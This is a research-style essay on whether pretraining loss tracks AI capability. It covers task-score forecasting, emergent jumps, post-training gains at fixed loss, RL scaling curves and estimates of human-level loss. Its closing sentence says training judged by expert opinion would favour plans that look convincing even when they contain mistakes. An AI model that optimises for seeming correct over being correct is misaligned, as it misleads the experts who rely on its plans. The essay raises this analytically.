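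Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this finding the "perplexity-capability correspondence". They credit the most general version to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found in 2025 that it holds across changes in scale, architecture, training settings and even tokenizer, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues assume the correspondence without retesting it. They need it because a model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU but can do very little. If lower loss indicates greater capability, researchers can still use such models to choose between two designs by comparing their losses.

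Tasks can improve at different rates as loss falls, but two models with equal loss on the same data should perform about equally well on each task. Suppose that lowering the loss from 2.6 to 2.4 raises a model's score on reading questions from 50% to 65% and leaves its score on long division at zero. Any other model that reaches 2.4 on the same data should then also score about 65% on reading questions and zero on long division.

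The condition about data is a problem when combining specialists. A merged model and an ordinary generalist might have the same loss on biology text after learning from quite different data, and the correspondence gives no reason to expect them to answer biology questions equally well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues also do not include weight averaging in their list of changes.

### The tokens that decide a task

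To see why the data matters, suppose a model writes solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution has 50 tokens, of which 48 are routine wording and two are the digits of the answer. Model A is a version trained on more solutions in the same style, and model B is a version that learned more arithmetic.

| | Probability of each routine token | Probability of each digit | Average loss | Chance of getting both digits right |
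|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.539 | 9% |
| Model A | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.469 | 6% |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.495 | 81% |

Model A has the lowest loss of the three models but is the worst at arithmetic. Its slight improvement on 48 tokens affects the loss more than any change on the other two tokens. Model B answers nine times as many problems correctly as the original model, but its loss falls by less than model A's.

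Training on one fixed corpus usually improves both kinds of token together, which may be why models trained on the same corpus to equal loss have equal ability. A developer who changes the data can improve one kind without the other. The merging law is ambiguous in the same way, since a merged model could lower its loss just by getting better at predicting DeepSeek-R1's phrasing.

### Forecasting the score on one task

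Developers would like to predict task scores as they predict loss, by fitting a curve to small models and extending it to large ones. One common approach assumes that

score = a × e^(cL) + b

where L is the loss and a, b and c are constants fitted separately for each task. Plotted against e^(cL), the scores should form a straight line. Lourie, Hu and Cho checked how often this works, using results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%.

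The simple forecast failed on the other 28 tasks for several reasons. On some, scores got worse as the models grew, or rose and then fell. On others, scores had no trend, were too noisy to extrapolate, or barely moved for a while and then jumped. The 39% counts only the tasks on which the simple forecast works, so it leaves out tasks where lower loss brought noisy or sudden improvement.

The choice of text for measuring loss can also change the conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes code. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, both groups performed equally well at the same loss when loss was measured on C4 text. When loss was measured on text in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to do much better, even at a worse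 loss. This is probably because training on RedPajama taught models to predict code, which lowered their loss without helping them with everyday scenes. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training corpus looked better.

Ord's worry about OpenAI's loss record, which rests on code alone, is a case of the same problem.

Even the format of a test can affect whether its scores follow a clear trend. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores went up and down in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but followed a clean curve in experiments that Magnusson and colleagues published in 2025. The two groups' experiments differed in the number of answer choices, among other things.

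Performance on some of the irregular tasks might scale predictably if small models were trained better. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. With only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not see even the scaling law for loss, and they needed 256 to fit it accurately. They say that this difficulty carries over to laws for task scores and becomes worse.

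Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, forecast task scores with a small neural network instead of a formula. They trained it on the records of 144 training runs, for models of 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For each new run, the network received the scores from the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities that the model being trained gave to 256,000 individual tokens, and forecast the scores for the other 80%. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 points for the standard S-shaped formula, which converts average loss into a score. The comparison favored the formula, because Hu and colleagues supplied it with the true future loss, which a developer would have to forecast.

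The token-level losses accounted for only about 10% of the improvement over the formula. Hu and colleagues had expected them to matter a great deal, since two models with the same average loss can have very different losses on particular tokens, as in the arithmetic example. About 90% of the improvement came from the network's flexibility and its use of past scores on the same task. Giving it the average loss as well as those scores brought no benefit. For forecasting one task, a model's past scores on that task were much more useful than its loss.

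The standard formula did particularly badly on two unfamiliar model families with different training data and designs, where its error was about four times as large as on repeat runs of familiar models. We would expect this if loss and performance correspond only under fixed conditions. All 66 tasks involved classification, and the models were small by current standards, so the results may differ for tasks such as writing a long report or a computer program.

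Hu and colleagues note that scores averaged over many tasks are smoother than scores on individual tasks. If seven tasks out of ten improve by 10 points, two don't change and one gets 10 points worse, the average rises by 6 points. A broad index can therefore track loss fairly well even when loss is a poor predictor of the score on any single task. Such an index is enough for comparing generations of models, but it is less useful for definitions of general capability that require competence in every domain, because the average hides the task that got worse.

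### Sudden jumps in ability

Researchers argued for several years about tasks on which scores jump as models get larger. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues documented tasks on which small models performed at about chance and models above a certain size suddenly did well. They called these emergent abilities, which would be impossible to forecast from small models. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests.

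A model might get credit for a ten-step task only if every step is right. If each step is a single token and mistakes are independent, the chance of success is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step | Chance of getting the whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.511 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.357 | 2.8% |
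| 80% | 0.223 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 90.4% |

Going from 50% to 70% accuracy per step is substantial progress, but a model at 70% would more likely than not score zero on a test of 20 tasks that each require ten correct steps. Going from 90% to 99% lowers the loss by much less but raises the expected score from about a third to nine tenths. A researcher who gave partial credit for each step would see steady improvement throughout.

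Scoring each step makes this kind of jump easier to forecast, but someone who needs a correct proof has no use for one with nine valid steps out of ten, so for them the jump is real regardless of the metric. The independence assumption is also too pessimistic for recent models, which often notice and correct their mistakes.

Changing the scoring does not remove every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at the level of chance until their loss fell below some threshold, even with scoring that allowed for gradual progress. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite later work describing some abilities as "stubbornly emergent". If every model in an experiment has a loss above such a threshold, extrapolating from their flat results will miss the jump. Neither side clearly won the dispute, and researchers can explain many jumps and predict some of them, but not all.

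### Post-training with the same base loss

All of this concerns the performance of base models or of models with similar post-training. Kaplan objects to treating pretraining loss as a measure of capability partly because it cannot measure what reinforcement learning adds. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) gives the figures from his post. The losses are OpenAI's, measured on its code, and the scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

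| Model | Loss of the base model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o answers more or less directly. The other two models with a loss of about 0.90, o1 and o3, are reasoning models, which learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The base model of o3 predicted OpenAI's code hardly any better than GPT-4o's did, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Some of the gain also depends on o3's longer answers, which take more computing power than GPT-4o's each time someone uses the model.

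GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Kaplan points out that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. The order of the scores does not depend on how the index spaces its points. Epoch AI's public index gives similar values, 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3.

GPT-4.5 also offers some support for the premise about loss. Neither it nor GPT-4o is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower. Lower loss seems to improve performance if post-training stays roughly the same, but a change in post-training can matter more.

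The gain in capability for a given fall in loss therefore varies widely. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to o3 in April 2025, the index rose by 22 points in 11 months while the loss fell by 0.002. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761 and scored 176.4. The index had risen by 27 points in 19 months, a slower rate than before, while the loss had fallen by about 70 times as much. According to 机器之心, METR also noted that the rise in OpenAI's scores had not accelerated in 2026 nearly as much as the fall in its loss.

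Anthropic's models show both effects. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet came out between June 2024 and February 2025. All three have a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test text, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The 2026 records allow a better test of loss because they include three unreleased internal models that can be paired with released ones. All six models date from August to November, so their post-training probably differed less than that of models made a year apart.

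| Released model: loss, index | Internal model: loss, index | Difference in index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1: 0.248, 174.6 | August model: 0.238, 175.8 | 1.2 |
| Opus 5.5: 0.243, 177.4 | September model: 0.231, 181.8 | 4.4 |
| Fable 5.2: 0.237, 179.4 | November model: 0.225, 186.3 | 6.9 |

In each of the three pairs, the model with the lower loss scored higher. Its loss was lower by 0.010 to 0.012, but the difference in score varied almost sixfold. Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher than the older internal model from August, although their losses differ by only 0.001. Three pairs are a small sample, and Anthropic may not have given both models in a pair the same amount of post-training, but the results fit the view that loss and post-training each contribute to the score.

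Developers can also raise a base model's loss without making the finished product worse. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining and adding training objectives other than predicting the next token. A developer could also move some next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where it would not count as pretraining. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so developers would give up almost nothing by making these changes. Kaplan raises this as a problem for limits on loss, but it applies to any comparison of loss between companies whose methods differ.

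### How much progress pretraining loss misses

Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when pretraining loss does not. For his 19 open-weight reasoning models, he fitted a formula of this kind:

predicted ECI = constant − s × base loss + 6.9 × release date in years

Here s is another fitted constant. According to the fit, if two base models predict text equally well but the finished models are released a year apart, the later one should score 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the rate of improvement at a fixed loss was 52% of the overall rate (interval 35% to 75%).

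The formula accounts for about 90% of the variation in the scores, which is a good fit for only two variables. But later models also tend to have lower loss, so with only 19 models it is hard to say precisely how much each variable contributes. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his computer. Fitting the models of one company at a time changed the estimate more than his other checks did, though 52% was within the margin of error every time.

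The 6.9 points also include gains from outside post-training, because release date stands for everything that improved over time but did not lower the base loss, such as better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, or pretraining data that taught useful things without making ordinary text easier to predict. A ratio like 52% also depends on treating every point as an equal amount of progress, whereas the order of two models' scores is the same on any version of the index.

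GPT-4o's successors improved much faster than this at a fixed loss. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 was 22 points in 11 months, or 24 points a year, more than three times Ivanov's rate. This may be partly because he included only reasoning models, so his estimate leaves out the one-time gain from turning an ordinary model into a reasoning model. He is also unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models such as OpenAI's.

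If it does apply, a limit on pretraining loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov warns that a limit might change the estimate, because developers would then put all their effort into post-training and longer reasoning. The result also matters for specialists, because developers make most of them through post-training. A set of specialists could therefore add a good deal of ability that would not appear in a curve of pretraining loss, so the curve can understate their contribution as well as overstate it.

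### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Researchers have started to fit separate scaling curves to reinforcement learning. These measure success at tasks, not loss. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the model attempted each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times after every 100 training steps. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeeded. The curve relates it to the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C:

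R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half the gain from R₀ to A, and B determines how steeply the pass rate rises. On a logarithmic scale of compute, the curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the ceiling. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, so it must eventually level off.

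The ceiling of this curve is as hard to estimate as the floor of a loss curve. For example, two hypothetical models both start at 20%, with B = 1. Model 1 has a ceiling of 70% and needs 1,000 units of compute to get halfway from 20% to that ceiling. Model 2 has a ceiling of 100% and needs 1,600 units to get halfway to it from 20%.

| Compute | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.5% | 20.5% |
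| 100 | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 50.8% |
| 10,000 | 65.5% | 89.0% |
| 100,000 | 69.5% | 98.7% |

A developer who stopped at 100 units could not tell the models apart, though one will eventually solve nearly everything and the other will keep failing on 30% of problems. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives this as a reason to avoid the full curve unless training runs are long enough for performance to level off. It instead uses a straight line, where each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. The line can hold only over a limited range, because a model that starts at 40% and gains 10 points per tenfold increase would reach 100% after six increases and could not improve further.

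*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that both kinds of curve fit existing data very well. For mathematics and the average across fields, however, its forecasts were highly reliable only up to twice the compute. Forecasts for coding and planning were more erratic because training was noisier. Doubling the compute is a modest extrapolation, and two curves with very different ceilings could agree over that range.

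Pretraining loss still matters for where a model ends up on these curves. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* compares base models after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models with lower pretraining loss consistently did better, and the relationship became more regular as the amount of reinforcement learning increased. Loss was a poorer predictor of performance before reinforcement learning, when the models had only learned to imitate example answers. A better base model may therefore have abilities that appear only after further training. GPT-4.5 and o3 do not contradict this, because they did not have the same reinforcement learning.

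*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* uses held-out problems from the same distribution as the training problems. A rising curve for mathematics therefore shows that a model is getting better at that kind of mathematics, not at law or at statistical questions with a legal side. Even if the curves for a set of specialists rose in every domain, they would not show whether the combination can handle a task that needs two of those domains. In Wang, Zhou and colleagues' distillation experiment, large gains in mathematics and in long documents did not reliably carry over to tasks that needed both.

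## Whether any value of loss marks human-level capability

The last premise in the argument from specialists to AGI is that the trend in loss extends to human level or beyond. Testing this premise requires knowing what loss counts as human level. Researchers have tried to find that value by measuring how well people predict text, by estimating the loss at which readers could no longer tell a model's writing from a person's, and by examining the abilities of earlier models. None of these methods has identified a value that anyone could confidently mark on a loss curve in advance.

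### How well people predict text

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how predictable English is to people. He asked his subject to guess an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, using only the 26 letters and the space. The subject kept guessing each character until it was right, then went on to the next. On one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times, and only eight characters took more than five guesses.

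The numbers of guesses contain the same information as the passage. The guesser's identical twin, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn 1, 1, 1, 5, 1 back into "THERE". Most of the numbers are 1s, so they take few bits to store, and that number of bits is an upper limit on the entropy of English. Shannon also derived a lower limit, and put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character for someone who can see the previous 100 characters.

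Shannon's upper limit is also a rough estimate of human loss. With 100 characters visible, the subject's first guess was right 80% of the time and the second 7%. A predictor that copied the subject's ranking and always gave its first choice a probability of 80%, its second 7%, and so on would have an average loss of about 1.3 bits, or 0.90 with natural logarithms. This figure isn't comparable to GPT-4o's loss in OpenAI's record, though the two are almost exactly equal, because Shannon's is per character of a biography and OpenAI's is per token of code.

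Human loss also varies a good deal with the person and the text. Shannon had only one subject. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, list later small studies with upper limits from 1.26 to 3.00 bits. They collected 172,954 predictions from 683 people online, using sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest upper limit they measured was 1.41 bits, and they estimated that it would fall to 1.22 with unlimited context.

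According to *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, a statistical model had reached 1.22 bits per character by 1996. The comparison is loose because the texts were different, but nobody would have called that model generally capable.

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and language models on the same web text. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses at the next token and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice didn't help much, since seven people who each spent about five hours guessing scored between 26% and 32%. Awkward tokens may explain part of the gap, which shrank considerably when the comparison included only whole words.

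Comparing losses is harder because nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 possible tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues instead showed 54 people two tokens at a time, one from the real text and one suggested by GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They used the answers to estimate people's perplexity, which was higher than the smallest GPT-2's. This supports the claim that human loss is high, but the estimate is rough because it covers only 120 positions in the text and many people are bad at judging probabilities.

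GPT-2, released in 2019, matches people's loss but lacks human-level capability, so matching that loss is not enough. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing coherently takes only one reasonable continuation, whereas predicting well takes accurate probabilities for all the plausible ones. A model can lower its loss by learning things that don't help it write a good essay, such as how common a surname is or how a website formats its dates.

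Average loss can also hide the tokens that people predict better than a model does. Suppose that on 95 tokens out of 100, a model's loss is 0.3 lower than a person's, because it knows more names and stock phrases. On the other five, which depend on following an argument, its loss is 2 higher. Its average loss is still 0.185 lower than the person's. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly argues that a model may plan poorly even if it predicts text better than people do.

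### When a model's writing passes for a person's

A model can predict text better than people and still give itself away within a few sentences of its own. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, therefore asked how much text a judge would need to tell a model from a person. Their method, the "Direct Approach", starts by splitting the loss in two:

loss = entropy of human text + average of ln(p_human / p_model)

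The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p_human / p_model) over human text, where p_human is the probability that people would write the next token and p_model is the probability the model gives it. If the floor of a scaling law is the true entropy of human text, the KL divergence is the reducible loss.

Imagine an ideal judge who knows both probabilities for every token and starts out undecided. If people would write the next token with probability 0.30 and the model with probability 0.20, that token multiplies the odds of a human author by 1.5. Over a long human text, the logarithm of the odds rises by the reducible loss per token on average. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about

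tokens = ln(100) / reducible loss = 4.605 / reducible loss

Real judges miss most of this evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this with a slowdown factor, which is how many times more text a person needs than the ideal judge. The last column uses a factor of 50.

| Reducible loss | Tokens for the ideal judge | Tokens for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 (Chinchilla, original fit) | 20 | 1,000 |
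| 0.05 | 92 | 4,600 |
| 0.005 | 921 | 46,000 |
| 0.0005 | 9,210 | 460,000 |

Predicting automation from this requires assuming that indistinguishability implies competence. If a model's programs contained more faults than a programmer's, a judge could use the faults to identify the model. So if an expert cannot tell the model's work from the programmer's over a whole software project, the model must be able to write one. Longer tasks need a smaller reducible loss, because small differences accumulate over more tokens.

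Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound on the training a model needs. Passing for human is sufficient for competence but not necessary, since a Go program can be far stronger than any person and still be easy to recognise as a program. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) makes the same point about producing a code repository that nobody can tell from an expert's.

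The bound is extremely loose. Using estimates from colleagues at Epoch, Barnett and Besiroglu gave the slowdown factor a 70% range of about 10 to 289. They gave a range of about 3,100 to 142,000 tokens for the length of text over which a model would have to pass for human before it could transform the economy. With the easiest values from both ranges, a reducible loss of 0.43 would be enough, and Chinchilla was already below that in 2022. With the hardest values, the loss would have to be 0.0003. They proposed measuring the slowdown by showing volunteers a text one word at a time until they were 90% sure whether a human or a model had written it.

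Cutting the reducible loss to a tenth by scaling alone would also take a very large increase in training compute. The increase is a factor of about 2.9 million under Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit and about 400,000 under the later refit, even if the developer divides the compute optimally between model size and data. Better training methods could reduce these figures, but the fits cannot predict by how much.

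The method is very sensitive to the floor, which is uncertain. If a model had a loss of 1.87 on the text that Hoffmann and colleagues used, the ideal judge would need 87 tokens with the refit's floor of 1.817. Raising that floor by one standard error, 0.03, would increase the number of tokens to 200, and using the original floor would reduce it to 26.

Another problem is that loss measures how well a model predicts human text, while anyone judging the model's work reads text the model wrote. Suppose a model writes exactly as people do, except that one sentence in 100 is gibberish. This raises its loss on human text by only 0.01 nats per sentence, so a judge reading human sentences would need about 458 of them to be 100-to-1 sure that the model had not written them. But a judge reading the model's own output would identify it at the first gibberish sentence, after 100 sentences on average.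 Barnett and Besiroglu's formulas cover both cases, but a scaling law supplies the KL divergence only for the judge reading human text.

Even a reducible loss of zero would not guarantee competence at work that depends on facts outside the text. A chemist who reports the boiling point of a new compound has measured it with a thermometer. A model that matched human text perfectly would write a plausible number in the same style without measuring anything, and nobody could tell from the text alone that the number was made up.

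The Direct Approach is no more encouraging for merging. In Wang and colleagues' biology results, merging an unlimited number of 7B specialists would still leave the loss 0.30 above the fit's limit for a base model of unlimited size. If that limit were the true entropy of the text, an ideal judge would need only about 15 tokens to identify the merged model, and fewer if the entropy is lower. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the text, so a merged model whose loss reached the entropy would be indistinguishable from DeepSeek-R1, not from a biologist.

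### Milestones from past models

One can look up the losses of models whose abilities are known instead of deriving a target. Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 with groundbreaking mathematics and expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. These values apply only to OpenAI's models on OpenAI's own code. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, which means it typically assigns the correct token a probability of 47%. At a loss of 0.69, that probability would be 50%.

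OpenAI would need five to six months to get from GPT-6.2 Astra to this range at the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to the 2026 models, or about three to four years at the rate before February 2026.

The difficulty also depends on the floor, which Pachocki acknowledges is unknown. If the floor is 0.40, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 19% of the reducible loss. If it is 0.65, the same improvement removes 64%. Assuming the exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit, the first case requires four times as much training compute and the second about 690 times as much. If the floor is above 0.70, OpenAI cannot reach the range without a recipe that lowers the floor.

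Pachocki also cautions that losses are hard to compare between companies, are detached from evaluations anyone could act on, and leave out advances after pretraining. The omission of post-training is a particular problem for using loss to mark milestones. If Ivanov's estimate of the yearly gain at a fixed loss applies to OpenAI's models, a model with a loss of 0.76 in 2028 should be considerably more capable than one with the same loss in 2026. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that post-training alone could turn current base models into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, OpenAI could reach one of the most important milestones without lowering its loss further.

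Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who objects that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Someone who knew in 2023 that OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.76 could not have inferred that its models would then be solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki matched the ability to the loss after both were known.

He forecasts a specific range of loss, 0.68 to 0.70, but "transformative" is too vague to test. A better forecast would specify particular tasks and how much post-training the model will have had.

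The objection applies less to using loss to rank models. Raschka observes that log-perplexity still correlates well with perceived performance in real use, even though it measures only next-token prediction. One could therefore expect a model with a loss of 0.69 to be better than GPT-6.2 Astra, other things being equal, without knowing what it will be able to do.

Some abilities may not correspond to any value of loss. Researchers normally measure loss with the model's weights fixed, so a model could reach the lowest possible loss on every kind of text and still lack long-term memory, forgetting each conversation as soon as it ended.

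### Whether copying people limits a model to human ability

Base models learn from text written mostly by people, so one might expect their ability to level off at the human level. At the lowest possible loss, a model's probabilities match people's exactly, mistakes included. Suppose people get a certain kind of sum wrong 10% of the time, always with the same wrong answer. The lowest possible loss on the answer is 0.325, for a model that gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the wrong one 10%. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 99% has a higher loss, 0.470, so pretraining penalises it for being more accurate than the people it learns from.

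People using the first model can still exceed human accuracy by always taking its most probable answer, which in this example is right every time. The model has learned what people usually write, and the usual answer here is more reliable than any one person's. Taking the most probable answer wouldn't correct mistakes that most people make.

Predicting what an author wrote can also be harder than writing it. An author can easily multiply 53 by 61 and then write "3,233 = 53 × 61". To predict what follows the equals sign, a model has to factorise 3,233, which is harder, and much harder for large numbers. Similarly, the chemist only had to read a thermometer, but predicting the reading requires a good theory of boiling points. A model also has to predict every author in its training text, and Shlegeris and colleagues suggest that this may require more knowledge than a person can remember.

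Pretraining therefore still rewards improvement beyond human ability, but does not guarantee it. Factorised numbers are a tiny share of text, so a model's loss is barely higher if it never learns to factorise. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes research arguing that models cannot learn some multi-step reasoning tasks from next-token prediction unless the training text spells out each step. People tend to publish their conclusions without these steps.

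Post-training removes the requirement to match what people write. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct proof whether or not a person would have written it. Search also helps if there is a reliable way to recognise success. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 99.3% chance of solving it at least once in 5,000 attempts, and a proof checker can identify a correct solution.

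Results from 2026 show that systems built on human text can go beyond earlier human work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an internal version of its Astra model that solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing open problems. For example, it proved that non-sofic groups exist, which had been a central open question in group theory, and determined in every dimension the largest possible volume of a convex body whose centroid is its only interior lattice point. The model generated the mathematical arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote versions that a computer could check.

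The tokens for all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of OpenAI's Sol model, or $200 per problem. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars. So at least some results beyond earlier human work did not require an enormous search for each problem. But the ten were a selection, and the $2,000 excludes the cost of training the model and of attempts at problems it failed to solve.

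OpenAI does not describe how it trained this version of Astra, so the results cannot show how capable pretraining alone would have made it. Epoch AI notes that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge, so neither stage would be enough by itself.

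Training can also take a model beyond human ability more easily in mathematics than in most fields, because a computer can check a proof that no person would have thought of. For a plan like the clinical trial in Brazil, developers would mostly have to rely on experts' opinions to decide which attempts to reward. Training would then favour plans that experts find convincing, including those with mistakes the experts missed.
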